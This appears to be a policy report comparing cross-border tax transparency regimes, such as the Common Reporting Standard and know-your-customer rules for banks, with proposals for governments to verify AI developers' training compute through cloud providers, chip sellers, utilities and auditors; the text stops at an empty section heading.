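# Lessons from cross-border tax transparency for verifying AI compute and training runs

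## What governments cannot see: money held abroad and AI training

Cross-border tax transparency is a group of international arrangements, most of them dating from 2014 or later, through which tax authorities learn what their residents own and earn in other countries. More than 100 countries take part, and economists have measured some of the effects. Compute verification is the newer idea that governments should be able to check how much computing power, or compute, AI developers use to train their largest models. So far it has only proposals and a few laws under which developers report on themselves.

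A government can tax its residents on income they earn anywhere, but the record of that income may be held by a foreign bank that cannot legally disclose it. Similarly, a government that fears what an AI system could do, for instance in a cyberattack, can write rules for such systems, but the record of how a developer built one may be in a private data centre in another country. In both cases, the government's inspectors have no right to go there and examine the record.

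Parrinello (2026), in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*, a review for the EU Tax Observatory, a research laboratory, cites an estimate that financial wealth held offshore equals about 7% of world GDP. Before the reforms, more than 90% of it escaped the tax authorities. There is less evidence for AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a proposal for AI institutions modelled on nuclear ones, observed that governments had until recently learnt of a new cutting-edge model when its developer announced it publicly, or earlier if the developer chose to tell them.

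### Three tax regimes

Under automatic exchange, governments send data on foreign-held accounts to the holders' home tax authorities every year, without being asked. They designed it to stop people from hiding money in foreign banks. Owning an account abroad is legal, but the owner must declare the income at home, and for decades many did not. A tax authority could ask a foreign counterpart for information, but, as Parrinello explains, it had to show grounds for suspicion, and political obstacles often got in the way. It therefore had to know something about an account before it could ask. In 2014 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, and the G20 group of large economies agreed on the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), under which banks report foreigners' accounts to their own government, which passes the data on. By 2025,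 125 tax administrations were taking part, but the United States was not. It relies on FATCA, a 2010 law that makes foreign financial institutions report accounts held by Americans. Both systems use third-party reporting, in which the bank files the report instead of the customer whose taxes are in question.

A bank can only report the owner it knows about. An account may belong on paper to a company, which belongs to a second company somewhere else, and so on up to the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the money. In account data from 16 countries that Parrinello summarises, companies and other legal entities held only 3% of the accounts but 48% of the wealth. Beneficial-ownership registers are government databases in which companies must name their beneficial owner. They are meant to stop people from using shell companies, which have no business of their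 own, to hide income or the proceeds of crime.

Multinational companies can book profit in a subsidiary in a low-tax country while their staff and customers are elsewhere, and countries have cut their tax rates to attract that profit. Under the global minimum tax, also called Pillar Two, large multinationals pay at least 15% in each country where they operate. If one country charges less, others may collect the difference as a top-up tax. More than 140 countries and territories endorsed the agreement in 2021, according to the EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*, which also calculates that a growing list of loopholes had since halved the expected revenue. Secrecy is a smaller part of the problem here. The minimum tax is interesting for AI because it reduces what a country can gain by staying outside an agreement.

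### Training runs and the arithmetic of compute

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which a program adjusts as it works through a body of data. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes such a model. It takes place on AI chips, which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) defines as high-end data-centre chips aimed at AI work. The paper uses "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are in different places, though developers usually keep the chips close together because communication over distance reduces efficiency. Some developers own their clusters, while others rent from a compute provider, usually a cloud company or data-centre operator.

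Governments can use training compute as a rough proxy for what a model can do, and a developer can estimate it in advance. Belfield concedes that rules tied to capabilities would be more direct. But developers often discover a model's capabilities only after training it, or even after release, and by then someone may have misused or stolen it. Training compute also leaves physical traces. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models, whereas a large run needs thousands of chips, a building and a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues add that very few companies can make the chips. They also write that computational power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". Measuring and reporting it are fairly easy for whoever operates the chips, but verifying it is harder for an outsider, as the arithmetic shows.

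The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a run. It is a quantity and not a speed, much as kilometres driven differ from kilometres per hour. The formula is:

**training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds**

Peak operations per second is the manufacturer's rating for one chip. Utilisation is the share of that rating the chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another.

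A chip rated at 10^15 operations per second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second at 40% utilisation. Over a 100-day run, or 8.64 million seconds, it contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A developer therefore needs about 29,000 such chips to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in American state laws, and about 2,900 to reach 10^25, the European threshold. Extending the run to 200 days or using chips twice as fast would halve the number needed.

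Belfield gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That is twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one, and on the same assumptions it would take 5,800 chips running for 100 days. He also thought a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP possible by 2030. By the same formula, that run would need 58 million of these chips, in line with his own figure of tens of millions. A project of that size would be hard to hide, but a run just above the European threshold would be easier to hide because 2,900 chips fit comfortably inside one data centre.

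Utilisation is hard for an outsider to determine. Suppose an inspector learns from a rental contract that a developer used 29,000 of these chips for 100 days. The run would total 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation, which is below the American threshold, and 1.25 × 10^26 at 50%, which is above it. A compute provider can count the chips and the days, but it is the developer who knows how heavily the chips were used and for what.

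### The reporting duties of December 2026

The European Union imposes the most specific duty. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can serve many tasks. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP in total, according to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines (reproduced in PPC Land, 2025). The provider, meaning the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will (Article 52, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Because companies plan large runs well ahead, the duty can arise before a run is finished. The notification must include the information showing that the model meets the threshold, and the provider takes on further duties, including evaluating the model and reporting serious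 incidents.

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed the law's separate rules for high-risk AI systems. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

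Two points about the EU's coverage are less settled. In May 2026 the European Commission said on its website that the 10^25 threshold was under review. A month earlier, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, had written that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company trains and keeps for its own use. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that it may. If it does not, the Commission might not be told about some of the most capable models.

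In the United States the duties come from the states. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026), applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Those with the largest revenues must also publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally (bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley). California uses the 10^26 threshold to decide which developers the law covers, but unlike the EU, it does not require them to notify the government when a particular model crosses a compute threshold.

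New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final amendment on 27 March 2026, but the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An earlier version covered a model only if its training compute had also cost more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final text follows California's definition instead. From January, developers will have to file disclosures with the state, publish risk documents and report incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. By October 2026 Illinois had also enacted a frontier-AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with New York's and California's.

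Federal rules once required more reporting. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the 10^26 threshold that the states later borrowed. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that companies were to notify the government of large training runs, large data centres in the United States, and large computing jobs that foreign customers ran on American companies' machines. The last requirement was the closest to a bank's duty under the CRS, because the company renting out the machines would have reported on its customer. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In July 2026 members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for incident reporting and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

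### Who files, and where the reports stop

Under the EU, California and New York laws, the developer reports on itself. In the EU, the provider first calculates its own training compute using methods from the European Commission's guidelines, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains. If the result is above the threshold, the provider submits a notification through the Commission's online platform. SB 53 and RAISE likewise put obligations only on developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have bound compute providers too, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Illinois also requires developers to have third parties evaluate their models. These evaluators may learn a lot about how a model behaves, but they are not in the position of a bank, which holds the customer's money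 and keeps the ledger.

The Governor of California (2025) announced a channel through which companies and members of the public can report possible safety incidents, and the law protects employees who speak up. These measures help when someone notices that something has gone wrong, but they will not produce a regular count of training runs.

This arrangement is like a tax return that the tax authority cannot check against a bank statement. In November 2026, several civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders to complain that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

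The reports also stay with the offices where developers file them. No treaty obliges the European Commission to share the notifications it receives with other governments, or the Californian office to share its incident reports. Finland and Norway have led an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed and the EU backs despite American resistance, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). That monitoring could eventually include exchanging data on training runs, but none of this is yet an exchange with forms and deadlines.

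### Why compare the two at all

Tax authorities were in a similar position with bank accounts before 2014, and the solution depended on banks. A bank stands between the owner and the money, keeps records for its own purposes and can lose its licence. A developer that rents its chips also relies on an intermediary, and Sastry and colleagues include reporting by cloud providers among the mechanisms they explore. Savers can move money to a country that doesn't require disclosure, and a developer can similarly rent a cluster abroad without relocating its engineers. A shell company can hide who is behind a rental contract, just as it can hide who owns a bank account.

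Each of these similarities has limits. A developer with its own data centre has no outside firm, like a bank, to report on it. A bank can read a balance from its own books, whereas a compute provider would have to estimate the FLOP. Belfield thought governance of the largest runs could concentrate on five to ten companies, while the CRS covers the accounts of ordinary savers across more than 100 countries. Having so few companies might make AI easier to monitor, or it might make one missing report matter far more.

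For these reasons, the comparison has to proceed part by part. A rule about who reports may carry over to computing even if the method for finding owners does not, and the pressure that brought tax havens into the system may or may not work on a country that hosts data centres. Measurements exist for tax, but conclusions about AI can only be inferred from the tax record, existing AI and export rules, and published proposals, because governments do not yet exchange compute reports (records of large training runs or chip rentals that one government would pass to another).

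## Who files the report: banks, cloud companies and data-centre owners

The AI laws now in force make developers report on themselves, while the automatic exchange of tax information relies on banks to report on their customers. Economists have measured how much this difference affects tax compliance, usually starting from a simple model of when people cheat.

### When cheating pays

The economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published the standard model in 1972. In its simplest form, a taxpayer owes €100 on some income and considers leaving it off the return. If the tax authority never finds out, the taxpayer pays nothing. If it does, the taxpayer pays the €100 plus a penalty. Let p be the chance of detection and f the penalty as a share of the tax. Hiding the income then costs p(1 + f) × €100 on average, while declaring it costs €100. A risk-neutral taxpayer, who cares only about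 the average outcome, evades when:

**p(1 + f) < 1**

Suppose the penalty equals the tax, so f is 100%. If p is 5%, the left-hand side is 0.1. The taxpayer expects to lose €10 by hiding the income and €100 by declaring it, and so hides it. If p is 90%, the left-hand side is 1.8 and hiding the income has an expected cost of €180, so the taxpayer declares it. The two choices cost the same when p is 50%. A government that could not raise p above 5% would need a penalty of 1,900% of the tax to reach that break-even point.

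*Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) uses third-party reporting to explain why most people in rich countries pay their taxes. With audits rare and penalties modest, this model would otherwise predict that most people evade. When an employer tells the tax authority what it paid someone, the authority can compare that figure with the employee's own return and investigate any mismatch. This makes the chance of detection much higher than the audit rate. It may be near the 90% in the example for a salary, but nearer 5% for cash from odd jobs.

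*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analyses a Danish experiment covering the tax returns of more than 40,000 people, half of whom were randomly selected for a thorough audit. Random selection matters because ordinary audits concentrate on people who already look suspicious. The working-paper version gives an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that third parties reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Since third parties reported 95% of all income, these rates imply that Danes evaded tax on only about 2% of their income overall.

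The experiment randomised audits, not reporting, and self-employed earnings differ from wages in other ways, so third-party reporting may not explain the whole gap. But evidence from other countries also links third-party reporting to lower evasion. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez cite American figures of 56% evasion where there is little or no outside reporting and under 5% where there is a lot. They also cite an experiment in Chile by Dina Pomeranz, in which random audit threats had much less effect on transactions that both buyer and seller reported, apparently because the firms had less left to correct.

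### Why large firms find it hard to lie

Third-party reporting fails if the third party joins in the fraud. An employer and its staff could agree to under-report wages and share the tax they saved. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez show that if no one ever revealed the fraud, the firm would report no wages and nobody would pay tax. But a large firm needs accurate records to run its business, and many employees see them. One of them may report the fraud after a dispute with the boss, a new recruit may object to it, or someone may accidentally give an inspector the accurate records.

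If each of N employees has a small probability ε of exposing the fraud, the chance that at least one does so is:

**p = 1 − (1 − ε)^N**

Suppose, for illustration, that ε is 1% and the penalty is still 100% of the tax. In a firm of 10 people, p is just under 10% and the fraud is profitable. At 69 people p reaches 50%, the break-even point, and at 500 it is over 99%. A low penalty is therefore enough to deter fraud in a large firm, even if the authority rarely audits anyone. In random audits of Danish firms, detected evasion fell as the number of employees rose, which fits the prediction.

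N counts only the people who know about the fraud. If employees know their own pay and nobody else's, the firm can still cheat on behalf of a few top earners. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez think this describes illegal corporate tax shelters, which save a lot of money and which only a handful of accountants understand. A firm's size makes it hard to hide a lie that many employees would notice, but it offers less protection against a false number that three people prepared.

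### What a leaked bank's files revealed

A bank has staff and detailed records, so it ought to be a good reporter. A tax authority can seldom tell what a foreign bank left out, but a hacker made it possible to check one small bank. In *When Bankers Become Informants*, Bomare and Collin (2025) studied files from the Isle of Man branch of Cayman National Bank, which a transparency group published in 2019. The files cover about 4,500 customers and 37,000 accounts from 2007 to mid-2019, and include the reports the bank prepared for FATCA, the CRS and an earlier British scheme. Bomare and Collin worked out which customers lived in participating countries, tracing many company owners by hand, and then looked for them in the reports. They left out trusts because British tax changes had affected them separately.

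They estimate that in 2018 the bank had no duty to report on 81% of the wealth that residents of participating countries held there. The CRS treats professionally managed investment firms, and many of the companies they manage, as financial institutions in their own right. These entities or their managers are supposed to report on the owners, so the bank does not. The duty had passed to trust companies, investment advisers and firms that set up offshore companies for clients.

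The bank remained responsible for the other 19%. It reported half of that wealth. Another 32% was exempt, mostly because of special rules for trading companies and for older company accounts with small balances. The last 18% looked reportable to Bomare and Collin, but they could not tell whether the bank had made a mistake or had information they lacked. In 2018 the bank reported 98% of the wealth that individuals from participating countries held in their own names, compared with 35% of what they held through ordinary companies.

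How well the CRS worked at this bank therefore depends on how fully the investment entities reported, and their reports were not in the leak. Tax authorities learnt of about 90% of the wealth if all the entities reported fully, and less than 10% if none did.

Bomare and Collin doubt that the entities reported as reliably as a bank would. Some are closely held, meaning that a few people own them, and those owners may also be the account holders. Legally, a financial institution is then reporting on a client, but the client controls the institution and decides what goes into the report. This amounts to self-reporting, and judging by the Danish rates of 0.3% and 37%, that could matter a lot. The practice is also hard to police. In 2021 more than 9,000 financial institutions in the Isle of Man filed CRS reports, and only 11 of them were banks.

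Bomare and Collin would make banks report on every account they maintain, since banks already collect most of the information under anti-money-laundering rules. Failing that, a bank could give its own tax authority a list of the entities it had left to report for themselves, with their balances, so that the authority would know which reports to expect.

The files also show that some customers closed their accounts before reporting began. In the quarter after a government announced an agreement, companies whose owners lived in the countries concerned were about 10% more likely to close their accounts than other companies. Individuals waited longer, and were about 3% more likely to close theirs in the three months before reporting started. Some of them may have taken the money home and declared it. Bomare and Collin nevertheless recommend that banks report accounts closed in anticipation of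 a new rule. The same problem could arise with AI, because a compute-reporting law announced a year ahead would leave time for a 100-day training run before reporting began.

### Cloud companies as the third party

The compute provider is the nearest equivalent to a bank for a developer that rents its chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require these providers to carry out know-your-customer checks, as banks do. The checks would apply only to customers above a threshold of total compute, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4. The provider would identify the customer's directors and beneficial owners, verify them against official registers and ask what the compute was for. It would then monitor usage, keep records and tell the government about customers that matched a high-risk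 profile, such as those whose source of money was unclear.

Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can keep a running total for each customer and convert it into FLOP. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, to leave time for the checks. A customer that reached the threshold without passing them would lose access. Egan and Heim expect the burden to be small, since few customers buy compute on this scale and those that do usually negotiate a contract in advance.

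The running total, however, includes compute for experiments and abandoned attempts as well as the training run. Egan and Heim estimate that it could be two to four times the compute of the training run. A provider that had supplied 3 × 10^26 FLOP would then know only that the run used between 0.75 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the American threshold.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for cloud providers: protecting models against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers say and cutting off those who break the rules. A customer can hardly falsify how many chips it rented or for how long. Providers normally have no access to the customer's code or data, but many record power use and network traffic, which help to distinguish training from other work, such as running a finished model for its users. In one study, software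 trained on such data told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. But researchers mostly ran the jobs in such studies themselves, under more uniform conditions than a commercial data centre would have. Heim and colleagues also think that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer.

Tax authorities have met a similar limit. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez cite research from Ecuador indicating that third-party information is less effective when taxpayers can offset it by changing items that are harder to verify. A developer whose provider had reported its chip-hours could likewise claim low utilisation, or claim to have trained several small models instead of one large one. The provider's report would still make it hard for the developer to deny having used the chips at all.

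Providers would also need a reason to report honestly. American banks had to report large cash transactions from the early 1970s, but regulators did not enforce the duty and few banks complied. According to Egan and Heim, reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. A cloud company that risks losing a very large customer by reporting honestly will probably need the threat of similar penalties.

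In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have made part of this compulsory. As Heim and colleagues describe it, the rule would have required American compute providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of all foreign customers, including beneficial owners, and to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a model above the threshold in President Biden's executive order. Critics said checking every foreign customer would harm privacy and American competitiveness while doing little against cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues were more concerned that the rule did not cover domestic customers. American developers would have continued to report on themselves, with no provider's report to check theirs against.

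The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its instruction to collect reports on training runs. The idea of identifying foreign cloud customers came from a separate order, which Trump had signed in January 2021 to combat malicious cyber activity. The revocation did not affect that order, but a government cannot learn what customers trained from their identities alone.

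### Developers that own their data centres

These proposals work best when the developer and the provider have separate interests, but among leading AI companies they often do not. Google builds data centres for its own AI products. In 2024, Microsoft had close financial ties to OpenAI and supplied it with compute, and Amazon had a similar relationship with Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warned that year of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases, because both companies profit from rapid progress.

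Both papers favour extending the duties to compute that a company uses in-house, so that it cannot avoid them by saying it has no customer. Egan and Heim thought this would probably need a new executive order. Extending the duties would give the government records to inspect later, but it would not bring in a third party. A company that monitors and reports its own usage is in much the same position as the closely held investment entities in the Isle of Man.

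The main difference between an investment entity and a leading AI developer is size. The entity may have one owner and no staff, while the developer has hundreds or thousands of employees, and the argument of Kleven, Kreiner and Saez applies to developers too. Many people would know that a large run was under way, including engineers, data-centre technicians and finance staff, but far fewer would know its total FLOP or see the reported figure. By this reasoning, a large developer would struggle to conceal an entire run but could more easily understate one slightly above a threshold. Employees who own shares in the company would also have a financial reason to keep quiet. The US tax authority pays informants 15–30% of the tax it recovers in large cases, but an AI regulator recovers no tax, so it would have to pay rewards out of fines or its budget.

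The evasion inequality also needs adjusting for AI. A tax evader gains the unpaid tax, and the penalty is a multiple of that amount. A developer that hides a run might gain a few months of secrecy or avoid costly safety duties, and the regulator may not know what this is worth. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a company that turns over €20 billion. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected fine is at most €30 million, and a developer that valued secrecy at €100 million would hide the run. If the chance is 90%, the expected fine could reach €540 million, and the developer would report the run. As in the tax example, an independent witness who makes detection more likely could matter more than a larger fine.

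A test of whether a cloud company is independent of a developer would have to look at revenue as well as ownership. A cloud company that owns 5% of a developer and has thousands of other customers stands to lose a great deal if it files a false report. One that has built a data centre for a single developer, and gets most of its revenue from that developer, may report whatever the developer wants, even if neither owns shares in the other. Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and, in the longer term, independence rules that a provider must meet to keep its licence or its access to advanced chips.

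Biden's order required companies to report large data centres, including in-house ones, but only above a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 of the chips used in the earlier examples. The 29,000-chip cluster from those examples would have been well below that threshold. The order also relied on owners to report their own data centres, which leaves open who else could confirm the reports.

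### Chip sellers, builders, utilities and auditors

Several other businesses deal with a developer that owns its data centre, and each keeps records for its own purposes. No country's experience shows how well they would report on training runs, so what follows is inferred from what they can observe.

A chip seller knows how many chips it sold, of which type, to whom and when. Heim and colleagues mention a registry of sales and transfers as one way to check on compute providers, and it would work equally well for developers that buy their own chips. A government could use these records to calculate the most compute a company could have used. The 29,000 chips in the example could complete about three and a half runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. The seller would not know whether the buyer had used the chips for training, used them to serve finished models to customers or left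 them unused. It would also lose track of chips that the buyer resold, unless the buyer had to report the transfer. If a developer designs its own chips, as Google does, the factory that makes them holds the independent record.

Builders know about a data centre before anyone except its owner. They know how much power and cooling it can supply, and therefore roughly how many chips it could hold. They learn nothing more after handing over the building, and the owner may later install newer chips several times. A landlord that leases space and electricity to an AI developer stays involved for longer and can see that the tenant is still there, but the tenant owns the chips and the landlord cannot see what they are computing.

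An electricity company is the most like a bank. It meters the site continuously, bills from the readings and has no stake in the model. Chips like the H100 draw about 700 watts each, so 29,000 of them need about 20 megawatts before cooling, and the 2,900 needed to reach the European threshold in 100 days need about 2 megawatts. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, only a minority of which contained AI chips. An electricity company could therefore help to find a large site but would probably miss a small one, and it might have no record of a developer with its own generators. Meter readings also can't give a reliable FLOP figure. Heim and colleagues note that power use does not rise in simple proportion to computing performance, and one meter may cover many unrelated jobs.

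Auditors could learn the most about a particular run. With access to the developer's logs and code, an auditor could recalculate the training compute and see which model the run produced, neither of which a chip seller or utility can do. But the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who sees only the runs on the developer's list cannot know about any that were left off. Sales records would help. An auditor who knew from the seller how many chips the developer owned could ask the developer to account for each chip's hours of use, and check whether the unexplained hours were enough for a training run.

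## How a report travels from one country to another

A foreign government can't use a bank's or cloud company's records until someone sends them. Before automatic exchange, tax authorities relied on exchange on request, in which one government asked another about a particular taxpayer. This caught few people, for reasons that also apply to training runs.

### Asking about one person at a time

In August 2009, France and Switzerland agreed to share bank information on request. A French inspector had to name a suspect and could not ask for a list of all French residents with Swiss accounts. The other tax havens' treaties followed the same OECD model. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) cites official figures showing that the United States made only 894 requests from 2006 to 2010, under more than 80 treaties. In 2008, a single Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000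 American clients with undeclared accounts.

The treaties also left gaps. In April 2009 the G20 threatened sanctions against any haven that did not sign at least 12 of them, and by the end of the year the havens had signed more than 300. Almost a third of these were with other havens, which counted towards the 12 but did not help the countries losing tax. Linking all 52 havens to every other country would have taken about 11,000 treaties.

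Johannesen and Zucman measured how the treaties affected bank deposits. They used confidential quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects banking statistics from central banks. The figures covered 13 havens from the end of 2003 to mid-2011 and were broken down by the depositor's country. Johannesen and Zucman compared pairs of countries that signed a treaty, such as France and Switzerland, with pairs that did not, before and after the signing. A treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. Some of the deposits belonged to companies that the treaties did not concern, so if tax evaders owned half of the money, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, their deposits fell by about 22%. Deposits that banks hold with one another did not change in response to the treaties, which suggests that the fall was not part of a general decline in the havens' business.

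Much of the money apparently went to other havens. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits in havens it had no treaty with by about 1.2%. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, but deposits rose by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the OECD's standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. After the French-Swiss agreement, someone taped one of France's richest people discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, with her wealth manager. The manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France.

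The evidence that money moved is weaker than the evidence that deposits fell. When Johannesen and Zucman allowed for yearly changes specific to each country and each haven, they could no longer detect the movement. They still favoured a single agreement covering all havens over treaties signed one by one.

Requests for information work when an inspector already has a suspect. The United Nations' *Guide to Increasing Tax Transparency* (2025) describes a South African company that claimed tax refunds on 6,300 kilograms of gold jewellery it had supposedly exported to a foreign buyer. The buyer's country replied within 120 days that the buyer had not traded during the period in question, and South Africa demanded about €33 million in tax and penalties. According to the OECD's *15 Years: Promoting Transparency and Cooperation* (2024), governments answer about half of all requests within 90 days,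 but 30% take more than 180. A government that relied on requests to learn about AI would have to know which developer to ask about, and a 100-day training run could easily finish before the answer came.

### One account under the CRS

Reporting under the CRS does not depend on suspicion of wrongdoing. Suppose a South African resident opens an account with a bank in Luxembourg on 1 January 2025. The bank must obtain a signed statement, called a self-certification, that gives the customer's name, address, date of birth, every country of tax residence, and tax identification number. It then checks the statement against the documents it collects under anti-money-laundering rules. If the customer claims to live in one country but has an address in another, the bank needs a documented explanation, such as a student visa, or a new statement. The OECD's *International Standards for Automatic Exchange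 of Information in Tax Matters* normally requires the statement on the day the account opens and allows at most 90 days in exceptional cases.

If the customer is a company, the bank also has to classify it as passive (it mainly holds investments) or active (it trades). The bank reports on the company in either case, but if the company is passive, the bank also identifies the people who control it and reports on them.

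After the end of the year the bank sends its own tax authority a record containing:

- the holder's name, address, country of tax residence and tax identification number, plus the date and place of birth of an individual
- the same personal details for anyone who controls a passive company
- the account number, and the bank's name and identifying number
- the balance at the end of the year, or a note that the customer has closed the account
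- the year's interest, dividends, other income and gross proceeds from selling investments.

The revised standard adds fields for the type of account, whether it is new, whether it has joint holders, each controlling person's role and whether the bank holds a valid self-certification. Of 124 jurisdictions, 84 plan to start exchanging the new fields in 2027, according to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025), and the others have up to three more years.

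Luxembourg's tax authority puts the record in a standard file with the records of other South African residents and sends it to South Africa. All participating countries use the same transmission system, which is managed by the Global Forum, a body of more than 170 jurisdictions hosted by the OECD. Almost all exchanges rely on one multilateral convention and an agreement between tax authorities, so a new member does not have to negotiate a separate treaty with each of the others. In 2023 governments exchanged data on 134 million accounts worth nearly €12 trillion.

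### Matching the record to a taxpayer

South Africa now has to work out which of its taxpayers the record concerns. Names and addresses are unreliable because people share names, move house and spell things differently in different languages. The tax identification number should identify the right person, since each number belongs to a single taxpayer. But the average match rate was only about 80% for the reports South Africa received on about a million foreign accounts, according to *Does global financial transparency improve tax compliance in developing countries?* (Johannesen, Larsen and Riedel, 2026).

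The match rate used to be lower. Sarfo (2023), in *Tax Notes*, gives OECD averages of 68% in 2019 and about 80% in 2022. Johannesen and colleagues imply a lower figure for 2019. South Africa could match about 60% of reported balances that year, which they describe as very close to the global average. The head of the Global Forum's secretariat told Sarfo that tax authorities had learnt from their partners' feedback which data were useful, and that some had set up hotlines for their banks.

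Most failures in South Africa occurred because the bank gave no tax number. Under the CRS, a bank may omit the number for an account that predates the rules if the number is not in its records and no domestic law requires the bank to collect it. The bank must then make a genuine attempt to obtain the number at least once a year until the end of the second year after it identified the account as reportable. Other records contain numbers that match no taxpayer.

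Johannesen and colleagues found little sign that tax evaders were persuading banks to leave out their tax numbers. Most banks gave tax numbers for all their South African accounts or for none, which suggests that the banks' computer systems were the reason for the missing numbers. The accounts without numbers were also smaller on average, more often dormant and less often in tax havens.

An inspector who has matched a report to a taxpayer cannot work out the tax due from the report alone. South Africa's tax year starts on 1 March, while the bank's figures run from January to December. The bank also reports what the customer received from selling shares, but not what the customer paid for them. In 2024 only 3% of jurisdictions used the data to pre-fill tax returns, partly because reporting periods differ.

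### Which countries can join

A country that wants to receive data normally has to send it as well. It needs an international agreement, computer systems to process the files, and a law that makes banks collect and report the information. The Global Forum assesses whether the country can keep foreign taxpayers' data confidential and use it only for the agreed purposes. The country must correct any serious weakness before it receives data, and the assessments continue after the exchange begins.

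Richer countries are much more likely to participate. Johannesen and colleagues report that by 2022 more than 80% of high-income countries had adopted the CRS, compared with less than 40% of upper-middle-income countries, less than 20% of lower-middle-income countries and no low-income countries. Two low-income countries, Rwanda and Uganda, have since joined, and they sent their first data in 2025.

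Poorer countries have as much to gain as richer ones, relative to the size of their economies. Johannesen (2024), in *Offshore tax evasion in developing countries*, found that financial wealth in tax havens was around 10% of GDP for countries at all income levels. He suspects that few poorer countries join because bank reports are of little use to a tax authority without the staff to work on them. The entry requirements add to the cost of joining, but nobody has measured how many countries they keep out. Developing countries without a financial centre were also under less pressure to join, because the Global Forum set them no deadline.

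Countries can exchange data reciprocally even if one sends much less than it receives. In 2023 developing countries received data on over 40 million accounts and sent data on about 12 million. The United States exchanges data under separate rules, known as FATCA. Its agreements with many partners include a political commitment to reach equivalent levels of exchange, but reports from American banks generally lack the account balance. An AI agreement on similar terms would leave other governments poorly informed, because so many leading developers are American.

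### Why the data arrive late

Governments have until 30 September to exchange data for the previous calendar year. The South African authorities may therefore not learn of the South African customer's account, opened on 1 January 2025, until 30 September 2026, about 21 months later. For an account opened on 31 December 2025, the wait would be nine months. If the customer closes the account in November, the bank reports the closure and the year's income, but no balance.

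A tax authority can usually tolerate this delay because the customer still owes the tax, and the authority can add interest and a penalty. A late report on an AI training run, however, could be useless. A 100-day run that began on 1 January 2025 would have ended on 10 April. Under the CRS timetable, a foreign government might receive the record almost 18 months after the run ended, when the developer could already have released the model and trained its successor.

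### A compute report, field by field

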